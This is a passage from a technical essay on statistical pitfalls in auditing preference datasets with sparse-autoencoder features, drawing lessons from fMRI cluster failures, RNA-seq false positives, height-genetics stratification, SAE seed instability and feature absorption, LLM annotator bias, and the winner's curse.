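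The model was based on the assumption that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so chance clusters are bigger than the model predicts. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an early version of the paper, showed that the statistics for individual voxels mostly matched theory well, and that the trouble came from the assumption about how neighbours vary together. An auditor who tests groups of SAE features takes a similar risk when using a formula that relies on an assumption about how the features are correlated. A permutation test, which shuffles the people between groups, needs no such assumption and gave error rates of about 5% in all the two-group fMRI comparisons.

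*Cluster failure* originally implied that its results affected some 40,000 studies, roughly the entire fMRI literature. The researchers then corrected this to "a number of fMRI studies". In *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the number. He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used a cluster threshold of 0.01 or looser, and that 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests.

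Flandin and Friston (2016) defended SPM's approach in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*. They argued that the model is an approximation for high thresholds, so its failure at low ones was already well known. When they repeated a two-group comparison at a high threshold (p = 0.001), they obtained acceptable error rates. They also objected that every person had the same invented schedule, so if all the scans shared a real fluctuation that happened to match it, the software would be right to detect it.

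In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered the objection by giving each person a different schedule, and the error rates were no lower. In *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) also reported the same rates after randomly splitting a group of similar people who *had* performed a task. Flandin and Friston seem right that the method works when its assumptions hold. But FSL's default threshold was 0.01, so many users relied on the method when its assumptions did not hold.

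The 2018 paper also shows that a stricter threshold may help less than expected. Lowering the target error rate from 5% to 1% should have cut false positives by 80%, but in the paper's test it cut them by only 31%.

### Outliers and features that are mostly zero

DESeq2 and edgeR, two popular programs for comparing gene activity, assume that each gene's counts follow a negative binomial distribution. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, ran both on 51 tumour samples taken before immunotherapy and 58 taken during it. DESeq2 found 144 genes that differed between the two groups and edgeR found 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists.

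The researchers then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data 85% of the time, and edgeR did so 79% of the time. Outliers were probably the main cause. These are extreme counts that are almost impossible under the negative binomial distribution. Many of the false discoveries involved immune functions, so a biologist could have used them to write a plausible account of how the treatment works.

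Li and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for large samples. It uses only the order of the values, so an outlier has no more effect than any other highest value. *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) found that capping the outliers also removes many of the false positives. In reply, *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that capping did not fix the problem in its simulations.

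SAE features have an even stranger distribution than gene counts, because they are zero on most texts. A t-test assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is usually true in large samples. But for a rare feature, the number of texts on which it is active must be large, not just the total number of texts. If a feature is active in 12 of 10,000 responses, its average depends on those 12 observations.

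When the two groups are the same size, a single enormous activation mostly makes the t-test too cautious, because it increases the standard error as much as the difference and so keeps the t-statistic near 1. The risk of false discoveries is greater when an auditor compares a small group with a very large one, as Goodfire's search does.

Suppose feature 3518 behaves identically throughout Dolci. It separates the two responses in 11% of pairs and leans towards the chosen side by 1.4 percentage points. In about 4% of data groups with 28 pairs, it will by chance separate no pairs at all. The measured variance inside such a group is zero, so Welch's formula takes the whole standard error from the other 246,821 pairs:

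z = −0.014 / (0.33/√246,821) ≈ −21

This apparently overwhelming evidence comes from 28 pairs, none of which the feature separated. The finding would also pass the same-sign check, because the feature is equally absent from both halves of the group. Rarer features cause the problem more often. If a feature separates 1% of pairs and leans by 0.1 points, three-quarters of 28-pair groups will contain no separated pair, and each of those groups will have a z-score of about −5.

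The default filters and ranking that Bhalla and colleagues use should keep most such rows away from the top, but an auditor who sorts by z-score instead could see many of them. The auditor can avoid this by estimating the variance from all the pairs together, because under the null hypothesis the group is no different from the rest. The standard error for 28 pairs is then 0.33/√28, or 0.06, and the z-score is −0.2. A rank test also helps, but because most of the ranks are tied, it does little more than compare how often the feature is active.

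### Longer responses and taller northerners

Even the permutation test failed in some of Eklund's experiments. When the researchers tested whether a single group's average response differed from zero, they often found too many effects, especially in scans from Oulu, Finland. They concluded that this was partly due to physiological artefacts, such as those from breathing, which were present in the data but unrelated to the invented task.

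Response length can mislead an auditor in the same way. If a feature has probability p of being active on any one token, and tokens are independent, the probability that it appears somewhere in a response of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

A feature for semicolons that is active on one token in 2,500 will appear in 7.6% of responses with 198 tokens and 9.0% of responses with 236 tokens. If rejected responses have 198 tokens and chosen responses have 236, the difference in length reproduces the gap for feature 3518 exactly, even if no annotator cares about semicolons.

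Measuring the share of active tokens does not necessarily solve the problem. Under the 1% threshold that Bhalla and colleagues use, a 90-token response needs only one active token but a 236-token response needs three, so rare features meet the threshold more easily in shorter responses.

Geneticists call their version of this problem population stratification. They test millions of genetic variants for an association with a trait such as height. If northern Europeans are taller for environmental reasons, any variant more common in the north will seem to make people taller.

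Beginning in 2012, several studies reported that variants associated with height were more common in northern Europe than chance could explain, and concluded that natural selection had favoured tall people there. Most of them used results from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies of 253,288 people. In 2019, two groups repeated the work with UK Biobank data on about 337,000 people of British ancestry, who are genetically much more alike than the people in GIANT's studies.

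In *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (2019), Sohail, Maier and colleagues calculated the correlation between each variant's association with height and a measure of how much the variant had spread in Britain in the last few thousand years. The correlation was 0.078 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵) with GIANT's results and 0.009 (p = 0.077) with the UK Biobank's. Ancestry could explain the GIANT correlation, even though chance could not.

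The two datasets' estimates of how variants affect height matched closely, and results for the strongest variants were fairly similar in both. The bias in each variant's estimate was tiny, but it was in the same direction across much of the genome, so it added up. Feature-based audits may have the same weakness. A modest length bias may not change the result for one strong feature, but a theme that the auditor infers from hundreds of weak features, such as "chosen responses are warmer", could be the result of the same length bias affecting each of them.

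The studies in GIANT had already adjusted for ancestry. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found no clear sign of selection in the British data even without this adjustment. They concluded that studying people of similar ancestry had helped more than the statistical correction.

Comparing siblings should remove the ancestry bias entirely. An earlier sibling dataset seemed to confirm selection for height, but a software bug, discovered later, had left the bias in. A newer sibling study, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, found a correlation of 0.012, compared with 0.022 in ordinary population data. So there may be some selection for height, but much less than the original results suggested.

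Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a difference between them can't come from the prompt's topic. But they can still differ in length, formatting or the model that wrote them.

An auditor can adjust for length by adding the difference in word count to the regression, as Movva and colleagues do. Their regression assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount. If annotators prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, part of the length effect will be wrongly attributed to features that are common in long answers. The adjustment can also remove too much. Including a worked example makes a response longer, so controlling for length removes some of the example's effect.

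Alternatively, the auditor can match on length by keeping only pairs whose responses are about equally long. Matching needs no assumption about how annotators respond to length, but it discards data. If a quarter of the 10,000 pairs qualify, the standard error doubles, and the z-score for a gap of 1.4 points falls from 4.2 to about 2.1. A dataset as large as Dolci would still have enough pairs left, and the experience with height suggests that matching is worth the loss of data.

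### Estimating the noise from the z-scores

An auditor can't adjust for confounders that nobody has thought of. In 2004, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed using the z-scores themselves to estimate how far they depart from theory. In theory, the z-scores of features that don't differ have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the great majority of features don't differ, the middle of the histogram shows how their z-scores are actually distributed. Efron called this distribution the *empirical null*.

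In a simple version, the auditor takes the median of all the z-scores as the centre, δ₀, and divides their interquartile range by 1.35 to get the spread, σ₀. Each z-score then becomes

(z − δ₀)/σ₀

Suppose the centre is 0.3 and the spread is 1.5. A z-score of 5 then becomes 3.1. Under the theoretical null, we would expect about 0.04 of 65,000 features to have z-scores beyond 5 in either direction by chance. Under the empirical null, we would expect about 114 to have adjusted z-scores beyond 3.1 in either direction by chance. The auditor can also use the fitted curve as f₀ in the formula for the local false discovery rate.

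This method treats whatever affects most features as background. That suits a search for features that stand out, but it could hide a real style change across thousands of features. It also does not fully correct for length in features that are unusually sensitive to it, such as one for closing summaries, because they are in the tail of the histogram.

A length gap that raises every feature's frequency by the same percentage shifts the z-scores of common features more than those of rare ones. A single curve will therefore be too lenient for common features and too strict for rare ones, so the auditor can fit a separate curve for each frequency band.

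### When nearly everything is significant

In a very large dataset, even a correct p-value may not be useful. For an effect of d standard deviations in n pairs, the expected z-score is

z = d√n

With 260,000 pairs, √n is about 510, so an effect of only 0.01 standard deviations gives a z-score of 5. For feature 3518, that effect would be a gap of about a third of a percentage point.

If the two sets of responses differ at all in length or style, a large enough audit will find that nearly every feature differs. Small biases also become statistically significant, because more data reduces random noise but not bias. A bias of 0.005 standard deviations adds 0.5 to a z-score with 10,000 pairs and 2.5 with 260,000.

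A *minimum-effect test* replaces the null hypothesis of no difference with one that the true gap is at most δ, the smallest gap worth acting on. The test statistic is

z = (|observed gap| − δ) / standard error

Suppose a developer would act only on gaps above one percentage point. Feature 3518 has a gap of 1.4 points and a standard error of 0.33, so testing whether its gap exceeds one point gives a z of 1.2 and a p-value of 0.11. The data are convincing evidence that the gap isn't zero, but not that it exceeds one point. If the gap stayed the same with ten times as many pairs, the p-value would be about 0.00007.

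More data therefore helps this test detect large effects without adding many trivial ones to the list. With 260,000 pairs, an observed gap of about 1.3 points is enough to pass, even with a Bonferroni correction for 65,000 tests. A true gap of 0.3 points would have an ordinary z-score of about 4.6 but almost no chance of passing.

Running an ordinary test and then discarding features with observed gaps below one point isn't enough. In a large audit, a feature whose true gap is just under one point would pass that filter nearly half the time.

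The choice of δ depends on the consequences of a gap that size, and training runs are the best guide to those. An auditor without training runs could start with the size of known biases. If length alone can produce a gap of 1.4 points, setting δ to half a point makes little sense until the auditor has accounted for length.

### Running the audit where there is nothing to find

An auditor can use a negative control to check for several of these problems at once, extending Carlson's placebo test to the whole audit. For example, the auditor can split only the chosen responses at random into two groups, then apply the usual pooling, tests and corrections. With the FWER controlled at 5%, at most about five in 100 such runs should produce any discoveries. If more than ten do, the p-values are probably wrong.

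*A comparison of methods for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data* divided samples from mice of a single strain into two arbitrary groups of five, and repeated this with five different divisions. Most of the methods it tested found differences between the groups at least once.

How the auditor splits the data determines which errors the control can reveal. *Benchmarking integration of single-cell differential expression* randomly divided each patient's cells into two groups. This can expose a poor noise model, but not the mistake of counting cells instead of patients as independent samples, because both groups come from the same patient. Squair and colleagues exposed that mistake by assigning whole samples to one group or the other. An auditor should likewise keep all of an annotator's pairs in the same group.

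The split should also be as uneven as the real comparison, because an even split would never reveal the z-scores of −21. The researchers who divided the patients' cells used ratios from 2:8 to 5:5, but an auditor who searches small data groups should draw random groups of 28 pairs and compare each with the rest of the data.

Shuffling must also keep each response intact. In part of their study, Li and colleagues shuffled some genes separately and then used software that adjusts for each sample's total count. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues pointed out in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* (2024) that a high count can land in a sample with a low total, where the adjustment inflates it. The shuffling therefore created differences in genes that should have had none. Ge and colleagues accepted this criticism but noted that it does not affect their main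 result, for which they had shuffled the labels of whole samples. An auditor would make the same error by moving a feature's ten active tokens from a 500-token response to a 50-token one, which would raise its firing frequency from 2% to 20%.

A random split can't reveal confounding by length, because both groups end up with about the same mix of long and short responses. The auditor needs a control that keeps the length gap. If the longer response wins in 60% of the real pairs, the auditor can discard the real marks and pick the longer response as the winner of each pair with 60% probability. A better control makes that probability depend on how much longer the response is. Any feature that regularly passes in these runs could be on the real list only because of length.

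*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a control that changes the model instead of the data. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could still predict from the model's activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive, presumably because even a random network preserves some information about the input words. If an audit produces much the same list of features with a random reader model as with the trained one, the two parts of the data may well differ, but the list is no evidence that its features are concepts the trained model has learned.

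## When the feature is unstable or its label is wrong

A valid p-value, properly corrected for multiple tests, can support the claim that a feature's activity differs between chosen and rejected responses. But the feature came from one training run, and a language model labelled it after reading a small sample of texts. Another run might not have produced feature 3518, and the label "praise for the user's question" might fit only some of the texts on which it is active.

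### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. They trained both on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each and the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then looked for each feature's counterpart in the other SAE.

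They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and only 30% did for an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

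Features that were active more often tended to recur more. Longer training also increased recurrence, while larger dictionaries overlapped less. This is a problem for auditors, who choose large dictionaries to find rare concepts.

More training data seems to make features much more stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one common design on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a counterpart in the reference, by the same strict standard, rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For an older design, it rose from 28% to 47%. The small SAEs already reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't indicate that features would recur.

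These percentages may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

### An unstable feature can still mark a real difference

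Instability doesn't make the difference claim false. Once training is over, feature 3518 is a fixed formula that turns any text into a number, and the test checks whether that number is associated with the text being marked chosen or rejected. The test would be equally valid for a formula that someone had made up. The seed affects only which formulas the auditor gets to test, and so which rows end up on the list.

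In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but the researchers compared only decoder directions, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose used.

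Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for unstable features being active less often. The unstable features also responded to more superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 correctly identified whether the feature was stable or unstable 88% of the time.

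Although individual unstable features did not match from run to run, together they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. If a preference dataset rewards something in that region, every SAE should register it, but each would divide it among differently labelled features.

An auditor can check for this by training a second SAE and repeating the audit. Suppose the second SAE has no close counterpart to feature 3518, but two of its features, labelled "compliments" and "cheerful openings", are more active on the chosen response in many of the same pairs. Then the difference is robust, but the wording of the label is in doubt. If no feature in the second SAE separates the chosen from the rejected responses in those pairs, the auditor should be much more careful about acting on the finding.

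Newer methods may reduce this instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and started a new SAE from the most stable ones. The new SAE was more consistent and reconstructed almost as well. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best combination of features for each input separately. Compared with the average of six existing methods, this improved the consistency of feature directions across seeds by 17.6% and of feature activity by 35.9%. The gains over the best of the six would be smaller.

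### SAEs trained on random networks

A feature could be stable and well labelled without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomized. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels for these features scored about as well as the labels for features from the trained models.

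Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few words, while the trained model's features became less tied to particular words in later layers. Common label scores didn't reflect this difference, because "active on the word 'question'" is an accurate label for a feature that responds only to that word.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The labels for this version's features averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

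This result undermines audits less than it seems to. An audit uses only the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, and in that version the encoder trained freely. Training the encoder evidently does matter, because when the researchers froze it at random values, only about 30% of the labels had an accuracy above 0.7.

Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone searching for rare concepts. The researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An audit could therefore miss a rare concept in the data because no feature represents it, and greater statistical power would not help.

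*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a test. The analyst chooses a score for the result, repeats the whole analysis on B copies of the model with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The researchers applied this to classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of the language model BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random copies. For predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies.

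An auditor could score each network by how well all its features together predict the marks on unseen pairs. Testing features one at a time would be impractical. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 65,000 features would require about 1.3 million random networks, each with its own SAE. Feature 3518 in the real network would also have no counterpart in a random one.

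An audit that fails this test can still describe the data correctly. The failure matters mainly to someone who, like Goodfire, uses the model's own features to predict what the model will learn.

### Split and absorbed features

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes two ways an SAE can divide a concept. In *splitting*, one feature in a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. In *absorption*, a general feature stops responding to some of its own examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead.

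Splitting a feature can hide a difference. Feature 3518's count of 620 pairs to 480 gives a z-score of 4.2. If a larger SAE split it evenly into four features, for instance by the kind of question praised, each would have about 155 pairs to 120 and a z-score of 2.1. None of the four would be significant after correction, although the responses are the same. In general, splitting a feature evenly into k parts divides its z-score by √k. If the difference is large enough for all the parts to remain significant, splitting instead fills the list with duplicates.

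Absorption can create a difference that isn't there. It occurs because SAE training penalises each active feature. Suppose one feature represents words that start with L and another represents "lion". On the word "lion", the SAE can activate both features, or it can build "starts with L" into the direction of the "lion" feature and activate only that one. The second option incurs a smaller penalty, so the general feature does not activate on "lion".

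Now suppose that 10% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones praise the question, but with different wording:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 6% | 3% |
| Other praise | 4% | 7% |
| All praise | 10% | 10% |

If a feature for the exact phrase "Great question!" has absorbed the cases where that phrase appears, the general praise feature responds only to other praise. In the audit, praise then appears three percentage points less common in chosen responses, with a z-score of around −9 in 10,000 pairs. The developer might conclude that annotators dislike praise, when they only prefer it phrased as "Great question!"

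The researchers detect splitting by predicting a concept from its single best feature, then from its best two, and looking for a jump in accuracy. They found more splitting in sparser SAEs, which use fewer features at a time, and more absorption in SAEs that were sparser or had more features.

But larger dictionaries may not always be worse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of a fixed set of basic features, starting with the most common. In their tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 features. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then came back when it grew further.

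Their theory requires the auditor to choose the right level of sparsity, which nobody knows in advance. But it matches the other results on one point, that common features are the easiest to recover. An auditor could therefore train SAEs of several sizes and trust a feature more if it appears in all of them. This would favour widespread habits such as bullet points over rare ones such as Goodfire's fish stories.

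### How well a label predicts its feature

Researchers score a label by how well someone who has only the label can predict the feature's activity. "Someone" is nearly always a language model, and there are several versions of the task:

- In *simulation*, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score compares these predictions with the real values. This is expensive.
- In *detection*, the model reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature.
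- In *fuzzing*, the passages have some tokens highlighted, and the model says whether the highlighting is in the right places.
- In the method that Movva and colleagues use, the model says which response in a pair better fits the label, and the score is the correlation between its answers and the feature's values.

Paulo and Belrose reported an average detection score of 0.72 for their Pythia SAEs. A quarter of labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues reported 0.90 for an ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and Ghosh and colleagues reported scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.74 for older-style SAEs on the same model. Guessing would score about 0.5 in these tests.

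A detection test typically uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, which makes labels look better than they would in an audit. Suppose the model classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the feature is active on 1% of the responses in a dataset. In 10,000 responses, the model will flag 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones as fitting the label. Only about 8% of the flagged responses will activate the feature.

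A good score also doesn't show that a feature would recur in another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features had better scores on average, but one of Paulo and Belrose's unstable features, labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

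### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

A detection test draws its passages from ordinary text, where a concept and its usual wording usually appear together. To separate them, somebody has to write texts that contain one without the other. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for features that seem to represent reasoning.

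They began much as an auditor would, by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that differed most between the two. In the main experiments these features had an average Cohen's d of about 0.7 to 1.0, so the differences were large and real.

The researchers then took the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination, counting effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of each 100 features showed a large effect (a d of at least 0.8).

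For 248 of the features that had resisted this, the researchers asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the feature responded to and to write counterexamples. These were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. After up to ten rounds, the researchers classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

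The paper also offers a reason why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose all reasoning texts share one cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise vary in many ways. An SAE that penalises activity with strength λ reduces every value by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.2, a cue of size 1 keeps a value of 0.9. But if the rest of the signal has the same total size and is spread over 1,000 directions, each value is about 0.03, and less than 0.2% of that signal's energy survives. This idealised calculation assumes a perfect dictionary, but it suggests that a feature labelled with a broad concept will often track a narrow cue.

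The standard was very strict, since a feature had to survive repeated attempts by a capable language model to fool it. Many features with uncontroversial labels might fail too, and it would be useful to know how the Golden Gate Bridge feature does on the same test. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, none of which represents it alone. Their results still show convincingly that a large difference in a feature's activation between two sets of texts is poor evidence for the most interesting label one could give the feature.

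An auditor can run the same test on feature 3518 in a few minutes. One test sentence could be "The great question of 1848 was who would govern", which contains the trigger words but no praise. Another could be "You've noticed something most people miss", which is praise without the trigger words. If the feature responds to the first and not to the second, the label should be "the phrase 'great question'".

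### When the feature changes and the concept doesn't

Let F be the share of responses in which a feature is active, and C the share that contain the concept in its label. The two differ because the feature is sometimes active without the concept (O, for other triggers) and sometimes silent when the concept is there (M, for misses):

F = C + O − M

The gap in F between chosen and rejected responses is therefore the gap in C, plus the gap in O, minus the gap in M. The developer wants to know the gap in C, but the audit measures only the gap in F. In the absorption example, the gap of −3 points came entirely from M.

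It can also come entirely from O. Imagine a feature labelled "apologies to the user" that is also active when a character in a story apologises, in a dataset where the chosen responses contain more fiction:

| | Rejected | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Apology to the user | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Active for another reason | 0.8% | 1.8% |

In 10,000 pairs, the feature is active in 300 chosen and 200 rejected responses. If these are all in different pairs, the z-score is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.000008. The feature really is more common in chosen responses, but apologies to the user are equally common in both. If a developer deletes all 240 pairs containing such an apology, the feature's gap will be as wide as before.

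The usual scores wouldn't reveal the problem. The label fits 240 of the 500 responses that activate the feature (48%) and almost none of those that don't. In a balanced detection test, it would score about (0.48 + 1)/2, or 0.74, which is slightly better than the average label in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs.

### What a passed fidelity test guarantees

Movva and colleagues test each label on 300 pairs for which the feature is nonzero. Even after their Bonferroni correction for 32 features, a label can pass with a correlation of about 0.18. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so that label would account for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Many labels will do far better, but passing the test doesn't show that they do. Testing on more pairs would weaken the guarantee, because with 3,000 pairs a correlation of 0.06 would pass.

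It would be better to report the correlation itself with a margin of error, and to require a minimum value. If 300 examples give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.67, which is much more informative than "significant".

Even a high minimum correlation would not catch every bad label. The apology label would have a correlation of about 0.71 in this test if the feature is simply on or off and the language model makes no mistakes. The test also leaves out pairs on which the feature is zero, so it can't detect cases where the concept is present but the feature misses it.

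Movva and colleagues write that a short description will rarely capture everything a feature responds to, and call their labels "only a starting point" for looking at examples across the feature's whole range. They also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to review the 47 features that predicted people's choices in five datasets. The reviewers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful, but an interpretable and helpful label can still be wrong about what differs.

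### Measuring the concept from its label

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by using the feature only to suggest a concept and then measuring the concept directly. The auditor defines what counts as an apology to the user and gives the definition and the responses to an annotator who can't see the marks or the feature's activity. The auditor then compares how often the annotator finds apologies in chosen and rejected responses. Splitting, absorption and the SAE's random seed no longer affect the result. Movva and colleagues did something similar when they compared preferences across datasets.

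The auditor needs to read about 4,400 pairs of responses, or 8,800 responses in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of feature 3518's at the 5% significance level. A language model can read them cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own.

Random mistakes mostly make a real gap look smaller. If the model correctly labels 90% of apologies and mislabels 5% of the other responses as apologies, the measured gap will be 85% of the true one. Mistakes that are more common on one side of the comparison are much more harmful because they can create a gap where none exists.

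Suppose 1.2% of both chosen and rejected responses apologise to the user, and the model detects 95% of these apologies. It also wrongly flags fictional apologies in 0.6% of the chosen responses with no apology to the user and 0.1% of the rejected ones. The model classifies more than 99% of responses correctly, but it flags apologies in 1.73% of chosen responses and 1.24% of rejected ones. With 10,000 pairs, this false difference has a p-value of about 0.004.

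The model and the feature are wrong in the same way. This can happen whenever the steps that are supposed to check each other rely on similar models, as they often do. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 to write labels and a smaller version of GPT-5 to judge them. If both models apply "formal" to any text with long words, they will agree and the label will pass. In some datasets a language model also chose the preferred responses, so its biases could affect both the marks and the annotations. Asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote removes only the mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

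Such errors often change the conclusions of real studies. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. The wrong conclusions included missing real effects and finding effects that didn't exist.

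### Correcting the annotator with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap judgements from a model with a few careful ones from people. The model annotates all N pairs, and people annotate a random n of them. For each pair, let g be the model's judgement of the chosen response minus its judgement of the rejected one (each 1 for an apology and 0 otherwise), and let h be the same difference according to the people. The estimated gap is

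(average of g over all N pairs) + (average of h − g over the n pairs)

The second term estimates the model's bias and removes it. This works however bad the model is, as long as the sample that people label is random, because the model's errors cancel on average. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

In the apology example, the first term is +0.5 percentage points. If people annotate 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, the second term will be about −0.5 points on average, which brings the estimate back to zero. The estimate's standard error is about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.5 using only the people's judgements. Without the model, people would have to read well over twice as many pairs to be as precise.

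The model makes only about eight mistakes in those 1,000 pairs, so the whole correction depends on eight responses. The auditor can make the correction more precise by sampling unevenly. The model detects an apology in only about 300 of the 10,000 pairs. People could read all 300 to find every false alarm, then read 700 random pairs from the other 9,700 to look for misses. Each of the 700 gets a weight of about 14 in the average because it represents about 14 pairs. This lowers the standard error to about 0.13 points for the same amount of reading.

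Corrections like this can't make up for too few human judgements. Baumann and colleagues found that common statistical corrections reduced false positives, but largely in exchange for more missed effects. This is expected if the corrected estimate is unbiased but still uncertain. With the simple random sample of 1,000 pairs, the auditor could rule out a one-point gap in apologies but not a half-point gap.

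The method also treats the annotators' judgements as the truth. If one annotator counts "I'm sorry to hear that" as an apology and another counts it as sympathy, the result depends on who read which pairs. The auditor has to settle such cases in the written definition before annotation begins, because expressions of sympathy could easily outnumber apologies in a dataset full of people describing their problems.

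## Selection, exaggerated effects and replication

The auditor measured feature 3518's gap of 1.4 percentage points on the same 10,000 pairs used to select it for the list. Even if the p-value is valid and the label is accurate, the true gap is probably smaller. A feature is more likely to reach the list when chance has inflated its measured gap, so the gaps on the list tend to be overestimates, a bias geneticists call the *winner's curse*.

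Suppose an audit of 12,000 features reports every feature with a z-score above 4.6, roughly the Bonferroni threshold. One feature has a true gap of 1.0 point and a standard error of 0.33, so its expected z-score is 3. The measured z-score varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so it passes the threshold only if noise adds at least 1.6, which happens about 5% of the time. In those cases the measured gap is at least 1.5 points, and 1.7 on average, so the audit either misses this feature or exaggerates its gap by at least half.

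| Expected z-score | Chance of passing 4.6 | Average z-score if it passes | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.9 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 5% | 5.0 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 27% | 5.2 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 66% | 5.6 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 92% | 6.2 | 1.03 times |

The winner's curse is mainly a problem of low power, and a stricter threshold makes it worse. At an uncorrected threshold of 1.96, the feature with an expected z-score of 3 would pass 85% of the time, and when it passed, its measured gap would be only 9% too wide on average. Correcting for the number of tests raises the threshold, which removes false discoveries but exaggerates the measured effects of the true ones that remain.

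An exaggerated effect can also make a true finding look false when it is retested. Suppose the auditor sees a z-score of 5 and retests the feature on 2,500 fresh pairs, a quarter of the original number. Taking that score at face value, the auditor expects a z-score of 2.5 and a 71% chance of reaching p < 0.05. If the expected z-score in the original test was only 3, the expected z-score in the retest is 1.5 and the chance is 32%.

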